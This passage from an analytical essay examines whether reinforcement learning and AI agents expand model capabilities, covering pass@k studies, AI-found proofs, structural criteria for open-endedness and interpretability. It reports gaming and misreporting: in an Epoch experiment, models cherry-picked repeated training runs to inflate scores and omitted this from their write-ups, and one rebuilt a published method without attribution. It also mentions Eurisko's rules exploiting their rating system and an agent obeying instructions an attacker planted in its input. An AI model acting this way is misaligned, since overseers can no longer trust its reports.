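where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model gets two of ten attempts right. Its pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts out of ten, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with the same models after RLVR. In mathematics, where the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, the trained versions solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version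 at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and in questions about images.

Two invented problems show how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, while the trained version solves A in 90 per cent and never solves B. The trained version has the higher average pass@1, at 0.45 against 0.16. With 128 attempts, both models almost certainly solve A, and the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving B. The base model's average pass@128 is therefore about 0.96, while the trained version's is 0.50.

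Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and found that the base models would already produce them. They concluded that RLVR sharpens existing ability and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

Even if this is right, the base model need not be replaying a fixed repertoire. If it reasons its way to a correct answer once in 128 attempts, it may be combining methods it learned separately and usually combines badly. It would then resemble a composing system that often misapplies its rule, and RLVR would make it apply the rule reliably.

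### Lucky guesses and rare successes

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 per cent chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Scores at large values of k could therefore overstate the base models' ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. On AIME, the base model did so on five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous seventh, and the trained model on four of six. There is no sign in these small samples that luck favoured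 the base models. Luck also can't easily explain the programming results, because a random guess almost never passes a full set of software tests.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts, each with a fixed number of interactions. Training expands capability if the trained model can solve a problem outside the base model's boundary. If both models can solve a problem and the trained one does so more often, training has only improved efficiency.

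Taken literally, this definition makes expansion almost impossible. A language model normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right reasoning, and they base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts.

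Whether training has added a capability depends on how many attempts are realistic. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1, so that it succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the probability to 0.9 per step, the model succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. By the strict definition, training has only improved efficiency, but users would say the model had learned to solve the problem.

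### Later experiments on reinforcement learning

Some researchers replied that Yue and colleagues had studied training that was too short. *CoScale-RL* (2026) reports that ProRL, a project that continued reinforcement learning for longer, claimed this can extend a model's boundary. *CoScale-RL* still describes this as hard to do without a large set of worked solutions.

Yuan and colleagues, whose string functions resemble the toy operations, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* is in tension with this finding, since reinforcement learning there helped only a model that had already seen some chaining. Worked examples with two parts were enough for large gains on chains of three to five. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed when a problem required both,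 and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed close to zero.

These results may differ because the models differed in how often they could chain skills by luck before training. If a model succeeds at a chain once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, it gets a success to learn from on fewer than 1 per cent of problems.

Findings from 2026 still point mainly to sharpening. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper treats this crossover as a complete account of the result, but the drop is too small to justify that. The two pass@64 figures equal 20/30 and 19/30, so on a 30-problem test, the combined length of AIME I and II, the model would have solved one fewer problem.

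*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that training helps when the model's most common answer to a problem is correct, and can do harm when the correct answer appears only among the rarer ones. The paper recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot, since the overall score does not show them.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems in this way and found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. The model also lost the ability to solve others, and over time these losses increasingly offset the gains. If a model becomes able to solve five new problems but can no longer solve eight old ones, its total falls by three despite the five gains.

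Some of those gains could be chance. If a base model solves a problem in 0.2 per cent of attempts, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, and another 256 attempts without any training would have a 40 per cent chance of solving it. The paper's other experiment is more convincing. When the researchers trained only on groups of eight attempts that had all failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on both benchmarks. These groups contained no success to reinforce, so the training presumably made the failed approaches less likely and left more room for others.

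How a model explores during training also matters. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), adding random noise to the model's weights during training gave higher pass@k for large k than standard RLVR. This shows that standard RLVR misses solutions, but a comparison with standard RLVR doesn't show that the model went beyond its base model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes models more reliable, and under some conditions it also lets them solve problems they couldn't practically solve before. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and it can't show what much longer training does to a much larger model.

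### Problems without a stored answer

The problems in these experiments had known answers, which a model might have seen. A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that is really open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

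Models produced new results in 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 long-standing maths problems, which its agents had produced in weeks. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 127 of them came with formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that most of the solutions came from a single prompt telling the model to find a full solution even if the problem was open.

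One of the formally checked results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to problems. One such problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge range of other hard problems. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is also NP-hard.

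Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, read the proof on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her judgement that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code in this field spreads information over a long string so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few bits. Moshkovitz did not recognise either of the standard codes, the long code and the short code, in the proof, and described the new one as a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper horribly written, with many irrelevant citations.

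Her verdict was a first impression, and Aaronson wrote at the time that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. But she knew the earlier methods well enough to notice when a proof departed from them. Aaronson mentions two other results that a model could not have reached by following expert opinion. One is a faster way to multiply matrices that uses a completely different approach from earlier methods. The other solves the unitary synthesis problem, which he helped pose in 2007, and the answer is the opposite of what most researchers expected.

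A new proof rules out replay of a stored answer if nobody had already written the proof down where the model could have learned it, but this condition can be disputed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that after OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Such a leak might explain one proof, but it is a far-fetched explanation for hundreds across many fields.

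### New combinations of old methods

A model may produce a new proof by recombining methods it already had. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were known but nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

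The October proofs contain similar cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He found the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. The model reused a published method, but it also worked out that the method would apply to these problems.

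Every formal proof recombines old parts, in the sense that it starts from axioms and applies a small set of fixed rules. A composing system that tried every sequence of rules would eventually prove any provable theorem, but with only ten options at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of 100 steps. A system that finds hundreds of difficult proofs in a few weeks must be very good at choosing which combinations to try, so the October results rule out blind search as well as replay.

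This also changes what counts as a new concept. In the toy example, no chain of the ten original operations could produce the next-letter operation. Mathematical proof has no exact counterpart, because every provable theorem already follows from the axioms and rules. When mathematicians call a construction new, they usually mean that nobody had defined it before and that it makes a proof manageable. Moshkovitz's description of the code fits this meaning, even if the code turns out to consist of familiar pieces.

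The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, seemed to require such novelty. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, written in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it passes several checkers.

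In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of how the proof draws on earlier work and adds to it. The argument derives from one that Stepanov used for a related problem. Alpöge guided the work towards combining two very different ideas, one of them new, and Claude then supplied dozens of steps that amazed him. The proof makes a new connection, which is enough to meet Tao's criterion. But Alpöge and Claude produced it together, so it is weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone than the October proofs are.

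### Holding people to the same standard

Some mathematicians would ask for more than new proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that its Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), written by a mathematician of 45 years, gives compressed sensing as an example of what he thinks AI would have missed. This method builds an image from far fewer measurements than seemed necessary, and it made MRI scans much shorter. He thinks it depended on asking the right questions, which current models would not have known how to do.

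Most human mathematicians would fail this standard too. Few have founded a branch of mathematics, and Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. His own trick came from another field. If applying known methods to new problems counted as replay, most published mathematics would be replay. An evaluator can still ask whether a system invents new concepts, but a system's failure to do so would not show that it has a fixed repertoire unless the evaluator would say the same of most mathematicians.

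People are better at retaining what they discover. A mathematician who has invented a method can use it the following week, whereas a model with frozen weights has its proof only while the proof is in its context or in a memory it can consult. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), human researchers adapted the technique behind the unit distance result within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture. This shows that mathematicians had added the method to their repertoire, but not that the model had.

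An evaluator could test retention by giving the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture a related problem where the new code would help, once with the proof available and once without. If the model succeeded only with the proof, it could learn from the proof but had not retained it. The test has to come before developers train a new model on the published papers, because the code would then be one more stored method.

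### How often the models succeed

So many problems have been solved that it is hard to dismiss the proofs as isolated luck. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem. Some solutions came from people working with AI, so the count measures what the systems contributed to mathematics more than what they can do alone.

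djbinder also checked whether AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a system can sometimes do by searching through many cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI systems were therefore not succeeding just by searching for exceptions.

The failures would be at least as informative as the successes. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and they solved roughly 9 per cent, but the company has not released data on which ones they failed to solve. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who responded to Proofs and Prompts, complained that OpenAI had also not explained how it chose the problems. If the agents solved only problems that known methods could settle, the results would mostly show skilled recombination, but the case for invention would be much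 stronger if they solved problems that needed new concepts about as often as the others.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested invention outside mathematics. AI agents had to devise a new way to train language models after their initial training. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. The first two models tested had never seen the SDPO paper.

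GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, or 35 per cent if we ignore how much Sol's method slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved even this small gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. If a method has no effect and its scores vary randomly around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the baseline on average. The models' records show that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

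Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without attributing the method to earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments produced poor results. None of the models matched the original result, even when Epoch gave one of them the paper.

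This makes the first two failures harder to interpret. A model that cannot make SDPO work from the paper would probably also fail after inventing an equally good method, so the low scores may reflect poor execution as well as a lack of ideas. Astra's score is evidence of replay, and it shows how quickly a test stops measuring invention once the answer is public.

The test also lacks a human comparison. SDPO was successful enough to publish, and many capable researchers with the same brief and computing time would have produced nothing as good. One failed task is also less different from the mathematical results than it seems, because a model that solves 9 per cent of open problems would fail more than nine times out of ten on a single problem chosen at random.

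Other evidence from AI research is consistent with Epoch's result. Prime Intellect let several models run their own research in August 2026 and found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ideas all resembled published ones. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. However, completing assigned tasks does not show that the agents can come up with the ideas behind them.

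According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea began to work only after Codex suggested a change.

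## Proposals to judge systems by their structure

Epoch's experiment did not show whether the models lacked ideas or the skill to carry them out. Several researchers would rather examine whether a system is organised so that its repertoire can grow than look at its score. They propose structural criteria, which are conditions on a system's internal organisation rather than its outputs.

An assessor could apply such a criterion to the toy systems by reading their designs. All three have the same benchmark score, but she could predict from the designs alone that the table system will fail three-step tasks and that only the learning system will gain 21 new two-step tasks from a lesson.

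### What a system's parts can build

Momennejad and Raileanu describe a system by two sets, P and C. P contains its primitives, the smallest units it reuses. Some represent the world, such as objects and states, and others are operations, such as comparing two things, retrieving a memory or checking an answer. C contains the ways of combining primitives, such as running one after another, repeating or branching. The closure L(P, C) is everything the system can reach by applying C to P repeatedly. If P contains only the number 0 and C only the step "add 1", the closure is the infinite set of whole numbers.

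A finite set of parts has an infinite closure when a combining rule can keep working on its own results. The toy systems, including the table that splits long tasks into pairs, have these closures:

| System | P | C | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table system | 100 two-step procedures | none | the 100 two-step tasks |
| Table with the splitting rule | 100 two-step procedures | run one after another | every task with an even number of steps |
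| Composing system | 10 operations | run one after another | every task that uses the ten operations |
| Learning system after its lesson | 11 operations | run one after another | the same tasks, plus every task that uses the next-letter operation |

Three of the four systems have infinite closures, so size does not distinguish them, and an assessor has to compare what the closures contain. Ten operations make 1,110 chains of up to three steps and eleven make 1,463, and only the larger set includes a chain that turns *cat* into *dbu*. Before its lesson, the learning system has the same closure as the composing system. A closure describes what a system can build from its current parts, so it does not show whether the system can acquire more.

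Momennejad and Raileanu first define open-endedness by whether the closure is infinite, but they add that size alone is not enough, because a careless choice of parts can produce an infinite closure just as easily. Any system that can run arbitrary programs has one. A new laptop with enough memory could run every program that anyone will ever write, so its closure includes every skill that software could have. An AI agent that can write and run code has the same closure, even if it writes bad code.

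The researchers therefore also require parsimony, meaning that a system should use the smallest set of parts whose closure covers the relevant tasks. On the two-step benchmark, this favours the composing system over the table. If each operation takes 50 bits to store and the combining rule takes 100, the composing system needs 600 bits for its ten operations and the rule. The table stores instructions for two operations in each of its 100 entries, so it needs 10,000 bits.

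Parsimony does not exclude the laptop, though, because some universal computers have only a handful of rules, and the closure of each includes every computable task. A smaller set of parts can also make solutions longer. The toy operation "drop the last letter" is redundant, because reversing a text, dropping its first letter and reversing it again has the same effect (*planet* becomes *tenalp*, then *enalp*, then *plane*). A system without that operation has the same closure but needs three steps instead of one.

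Momennejad and Raileanu suggest applying the theory by counting how often the same primitive appears in different families of tasks. A primitive that worked in only one family would probably be a memorised fragment. Assessors could also remove a primitive from a network and check whether the expected failures follow, or test the network on longer chains than it met in training. This last test is the same as giving the toy systems three-step tasks, and it does not require looking inside the system. They report no results from any of these measurements. A system that transferred widely between unfamiliar settings without a compact set of reusable operations would count against their theory. Some researchers expect such a system because they think wide generalisation will come from more data and computation.

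### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

A closure also leaves out how hard its members are to find. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, include this cost in their account of what makes a new primitive worth having. They give the system a search budget B and write ℓ(f) for the length of the shortest solution to task f that it can find within that budget. If it finds none, ℓ(f) is infinite. With the new primitive π available, the length becomes ℓ′(f). The primitive is "generative" for a family of tasks if it meets two conditions:

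- It shortens the solutions by more than it costs to describe: ℓ(π) + Σ ℓ′(f) < Σ ℓ(f).
- It brings some tasks within the budget that were out of reach before.

Suppose a toy system lacks the operation "drop the last letter" and can try 1,000 chains of its other nine operations. It can try all 819 chains of up to three steps, but only 181 of the 6,561 four-step chains. Dropping the last letter and then doubling every letter takes four steps with these operations, so the system will probably not find a way to do it. If it adds "drop the last letter" as a single operation, the same task takes two steps, and the search reaches it within the first 110 chains. The closure has not changed, but the task is now feasible. However, ten operations make 1,110 chains of up to three steps, so the system can no longer try all of them.

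However, the formula needs correcting, because its right-hand side is infinite if any task in the family initially has no solution within the budget. The first condition then holds automatically if the new primitive makes every task solvable, and fails if any task stays unsolved, however much the primitive helps with the others. Assigning a large but finite value to each unsolved task would fix this.

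Cao and Yang's "vocabulary gap" is the difficulty of inventing and keeping such primitives instead of recombining inherited ones. They imagine a model that has never met mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They believe that no current system would form the concept of number from this and keep it for later. They object that theories based on composition take the parts for granted. Momennejad and Raileanu do allow a system to find new primitives, but one of their main methods is to combine a recurring sequence into a single unit, which reduces search without enlarging the closure.

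The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but the result takes years, as with a new drug. In harder cases, the tasks that would show the primitive's value do not exist yet. A toy system that kept only what raised its score on the original 100 tasks would discard the next-letter operation, because none of those tasks uses it.

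Cao and Yang rank systems on a ladder from L0 to L3. Ordinary chat assistants are at L0. L1 includes systems such as AlphaEvolve, which generate programs, score them with a fixed automatic check and improve on the best. DreamCoder is at L2 because it turns recurring pieces of its programs into library functions for later use, although people still supply the tasks and the standard of success. An L3 system would invent both its concepts and its standards, but Cao and Yang found none in July 2026. They ranked the systems by what their designs allow and did not measure how any particular primitive changed what a system could solve.

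The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, published less than three months later, gives some reason to doubt this ranking. The new code central to the proof would count as a generative primitive if it made other proofs feasible, though the model would still need a way to retain it. The verifier gap remains, because people chose the problem and a proof checker supplied the standard for judging the proof.

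Cao and Yang want assessors to remove a supposed concept from a system and see whether its performance falls, because impressions of novelty have been wrong before. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to invent mathematical concepts by making random changes to small programs. Lenat and a colleague later traced much of this success to the programming language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules for judging ideas, and some of its rules earned high ratings by exploiting the rating system.

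### Keeping change under control

A system that revises its own standards may drift from its original goals, as Eurisko's rules did. *SMGI* (Osmani, 2026) makes control over such changes part of the definition of general intelligence. Its Structural Model of General Intelligence describes a learning system by six components, θ = (r, H, Π, L, E, M): its representations (r), the hypotheses it can consider (H), its initial preferences among them (Π), the evaluators by which it judges results (L), the environments it should handle (E) and its memory (M). This L is unrelated to the closure L(P, C).

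As its tasks, tools and surroundings change, the system has to meet four obligations:

- **Closure.** It stays within a set of acceptable states. (Momennejad and Raileanu use the same word for everything a system can build.)
- **Stability.** Repeated adaptation does not make its state drift without limit.
- **Bounded capacity.** The range of hypotheses it can consider stays small enough for its data to support reliable predictions.
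- **Evaluative invariance.** A protected core of its standards stays the same.

In one of Osmani's examples, an agent with tools moves from a harmless setting to one where an attacker has planted instructions in the material it reads. The agent may start to give safety more weight, but any update to its standards has to preserve a fixed limit on expected safety violations and pass a set of adversarial tests.

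An assessor would ask the developer for a list of permitted changes, evidence of stability, a measure of capacity and proof that the protected standards survive updates. Osmani describes his contribution as mainly theoretical, though he proposes a way to measure structural growth. He classifies language models as a restricted case because their representations stay fixed after training, their standard of success comes from outside and their only memory is the context window.

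His obligations limit how a system may change but do not require it to change. A table system that never alters its 100 procedures meets all four obligations, because it stays in one state and so cannot drift or change its capacity or standards. The learning system could do worse, because if capacity means the length of the system's description, a learner that could always add one more operation would eventually exceed any bound.

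Osmani's conclusion adds a criterion closer to expansion, which requires the structure to grow with the family of environments while the risk stays bounded. If "structure" means the system's own parts, this rules out the frozen table. But it also counts against the composing system, which can take on three-step tasks without new parts.

A system fails Osmani's test if a permitted change pushes it outside the acceptable states or breaks a protected standard. It is harder to say what would refute the theory itself. Osmani notes that there may be no acceptable states in a chaotic environment or under very strict constraints, and he treats this as a problem for the system's designers.

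### Five pillars

Subasioglu and Subasioglu apply their criteria to four kinds of system. They derive five "pillars" from research on human cognition and state what an assessor should look for in each:

- **Embodied sensory fusion:** the system represents at least two kinds of input in a common form, and acquires at least one of them through its own actions.
- **Core directives:** it has basic drives from which it derives goals, and it keeps exploring when nobody rewards it.
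- **Dynamic schemata:** it can revise one piece of knowledge without full retraining, and apply existing knowledge in a domain absent from its training.
- **Multi-expert architecture:** it has specialised parts that influence one another in both directions.
- **Orchestration layer:** it coordinates those parts, and notices and corrects its own errors without being asked.

The ratings cover a leading multimodal language model, a type of robot-control model, and two older designs, Soar and LIDA, which model the human mind as a whole. When Soar cannot determine its next step, it treats the difficulty as a new problem and saves the solution as a rule. The ratings are based on published descriptions, not tests, and "partial" means that those descriptions do not settle the case.

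| Pillar | Language model | Robot model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | no | yes | partial | partial |
| Core directives | no | no | no | partial |
| Dynamic schemata | no | no | yes | yes |
| Multi-expert architecture | partial | partial | yes | yes |
| Orchestration layer | partial | no | yes | yes |
| Level | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

A system's level is the number of pillars it has, but some pillars depend on others. A multi-expert architecture counts only if the system also has embodied sensory fusion or dynamic schemata. An orchestration layer counts only if the system has both dynamic schemata and a multi-expert architecture. The language model has neither embodied sensory fusion nor dynamic schemata, so neither of its partial marks can count, and its level should be 0.

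The older designs rank highest, although the language model can do far more. Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept this result and take it as evidence that capability and architectural completeness no longer go together. But the ranking makes it harder to justify using the levels to predict which systems will master new tasks, since language models have solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. The pillars describe how closely a system's organisation resembles that of a human mind, and this resemblance may not determine whether the system's repertoire can grow.

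Dynamic schemata come closest to that ability. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that only a system with structured, addressable knowledge could revise one item without retraining. In the toy table system, each of the 100 entries has its own address, so someone can easily change one without touching the rest. The system would fail to apply its knowledge in a new domain, but an evaluator could find that out without seeing the table.

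Their theory also makes a testable prediction, that two copies of a system with identical experience but different core directives will organise their knowledge differently. Their second distinctive claim is that a mind needs a network of associations that stays active between tasks, with only a fraction of its activity reaching deliberate thought. If both claims are false, they say, the framework merely restates an existing consensus about cognition for a new audience.

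Wang and Ji's *AGI as Second Being* (2025) is the structural proposal furthest from engineering. It asks what kind of being a system is, and requires the system to generate new categories, reconcile them by giving reasons, and keep an identity over time. It calls generating categories a falsifiable criterion, but an assessor would have to decide whether a category was absent from the system's earlier framework and whether the system had a good enough reason to add it.

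### Structure without the ability, and the ability without the structure

Even a laptop has an infinite closure, so requiring one excludes too little, but a strict enough requirement for novelty excludes every system. Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that no fixed architecture can generate irreducibly new information, because an isolated system's design, its starting state and the number of steps it has run are enough to describe its whole history. If the design and starting state take a billion bits to describe, running for 10^15 steps adds only about 50 bits to the description.

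Hegelich and colleagues accept that this limit covers all physical systems, which would include an isolated human brain. They look instead to groups with a lasting external memory, but a group and its archive are also physical, so it is hard to see how they would escape the limit. The limit also doesn't apply to a system that takes in information from outside, such as the toy learning system, which got its eleventh operation from a teacher.

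A less extreme criterion can still require the wrong structure. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 structural constraints on general intelligence, using evidence from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi relies on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of multiple realisability, that things of the same kind can have very different make-ups. Money, for instance, can be coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer. Bakshi concludes that constraints at one level of description do not reduce to those at another, so no single advance in architecture can meet all 23. But multiple realisability makes it risky to insist on a particular architecture, because another one might produce the same ability.

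Subasioglu and Subasioglu say language models lack dynamic schemata because nobody can revise one item in the weights without retraining, and they do not count retrieval from an outside store. Yet the agents in *Learning on the Job*, which were built on frozen language models, improved by using an external memory. An assessor who examined only the weights would conclude that such an agent could not keep what it learned.

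Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so it is hard to tell which of their features are necessary for it. Bakshi tries to avoid this problem by keeping only constraints that any general intelligence would have to meet, but deciding which constraints qualify still depends heavily on the human example.

A system with a suitable structure can also perform badly because of its training. An assessor who knew only the structure would have had to rate all of Liška and colleagues' networks the same, although few of them did well on the withheld inputs. Similarly, a composing system with a perfect combining rule could fail any of the 271 three-step tasks that involve sorting if it had learned a faulty way to sort letters.

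Subasioglu and Subasioglu avoid part of this problem by examining the trained system instead of its design. They originally wanted each component to be a distinct module, but research on trained networks has found useful functions spread across many artificial neurons. They now count a component as present if interfering with the features behind it changes the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

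### A dilemma for structural criteria

A structural criterion seems to add nothing to a good enough behavioural test. If a structural difference between two systems never affects what they do on any task, as with the composing system and its twin that stores letters as numbers, it has no practical consequence for their users. If the difference does affect what they do, an evaluator could in principle set a task that reveals it, as three-step tasks do for the table and composing systems.

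Some of the proposals fit this argument well. Subasioglu and Subasioglu concede that their criteria for all five pillars describe behaviour, but argue that this is acceptable when only a system with the right structure could behave that way. Bakshi ties each of five predictions to a family of benchmarks and states what result would refute it. Wang and Ji want to know what kind of being a system is, and someone with that aim might care about a structural difference that never shows in behaviour. But such a difference could not affect whether the system's repertoire will grow.

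The best reply is that a task that would reveal the difference in principle is often hard to find or run in practice. An evaluator can set the task only if she has thought of it and has the resources to run it, and knowing the system's structure can warn her before then. For example, she could have predicted from the splitting table's rule that it would fail on three-step tasks, even though thousands of four-step tasks would not have revealed this failure.

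Random tests are likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a composing system fails on only one particular sequence of five operations. There are 100,000 possible five-operation sequences, so a random sample of 1,000 five-step tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of including the one that fails. An engineer who read the system's rules could notice the exception without running any tasks.

Other failures take a long time to appear. Suppose an agent saves ten new rules a week in a memory with room for 1,000. Testing whether it can keep adding rules for five years would take five years, but the developer can already tell from the agent's design that the memory will be full in about two, and can enlarge it before then.

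Waiting for a failure can also be dangerous. Osmani points out that two systems may perform equally well in one setting but respond differently to their evaluators, a difference that may matter only after the setting changes. The tool-using agent he describes might behave safely for months before it received an attacker's instructions. Its owner would want to learn from the design, before an attack, that nothing prevents the agent from obeying them.

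These warnings depend on knowing how a structure leads to a failure. We know this for the toy systems because we can read every rule. In a trained network, an assessor first has to find the structure and then show that it predicts the network's behaviour, using behavioural tests on systems where such tests are practical. She also has to allow for false alarms, since a system that lacks the expected part may succeed in another way.

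The proposals so far rest mainly on argument and published descriptions of systems, but assessors could test any of them directly. They could take 40 systems with similar benchmark scores, use a proposal's criterion to rate 20 as able to grow and 20 as unable, and then teach all 40 something new. If 16 of the first group and four of the second could combine the new material with what they had learned before, the criterion would have predicted a difference that the benchmark scores did not. If ten in each group succeeded, the ratings would have been no better than chance.

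## What inspecting a model's internals can add

An assessor can apply a structural criterion to a trained network only if she can find the structure in its weights. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside such networks. They look for features, patterns of internal activity that represent something, such as a place name or a range of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that features alone do not explain behaviour, because much of it comes from many parts working together across the network's layers. A group of parts that produces a particular behaviour is called a circuit.

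Researchers test an idea about a circuit by changing a part that seems to matter and checking whether the output changes as they expected. They can switch the part off (ablation) or replace its activity with its activity on a different input (patching).

Ablation would reveal differences between the toy systems that don't show up in their scores. Suppose an inspector compares the composing system with the table system that splits long tasks into pairs. Both solve every two-step and four-step task. She disables the "reverse" operation in the composing system and the entry for "reverse, then drop the first letter" in the table.

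| | Composing system without "reverse" | Splitting table without one entry |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step tasks lost (of 100) | 19 | 1 |
| Four-step tasks lost (of 10,000) | 3,439 | 199 |

The losses suggest that the second system works with pairs of operations, so she can predict, before setting any three-step tasks, that it will fail on them.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes in a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The two networks give practically the same output for every input, which makes their behaviour much more alike than that of two systems with the same benchmark score.

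The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the program altered the networks behind them to make the next generation. The process had no fixed target. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces. For the second network, the researchers started with the same arrangement of neurons but random weights, then used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, to train it to copy the skull.

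Each neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes and mouth. The pictures from the trained network are irregular and patchy, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final output.

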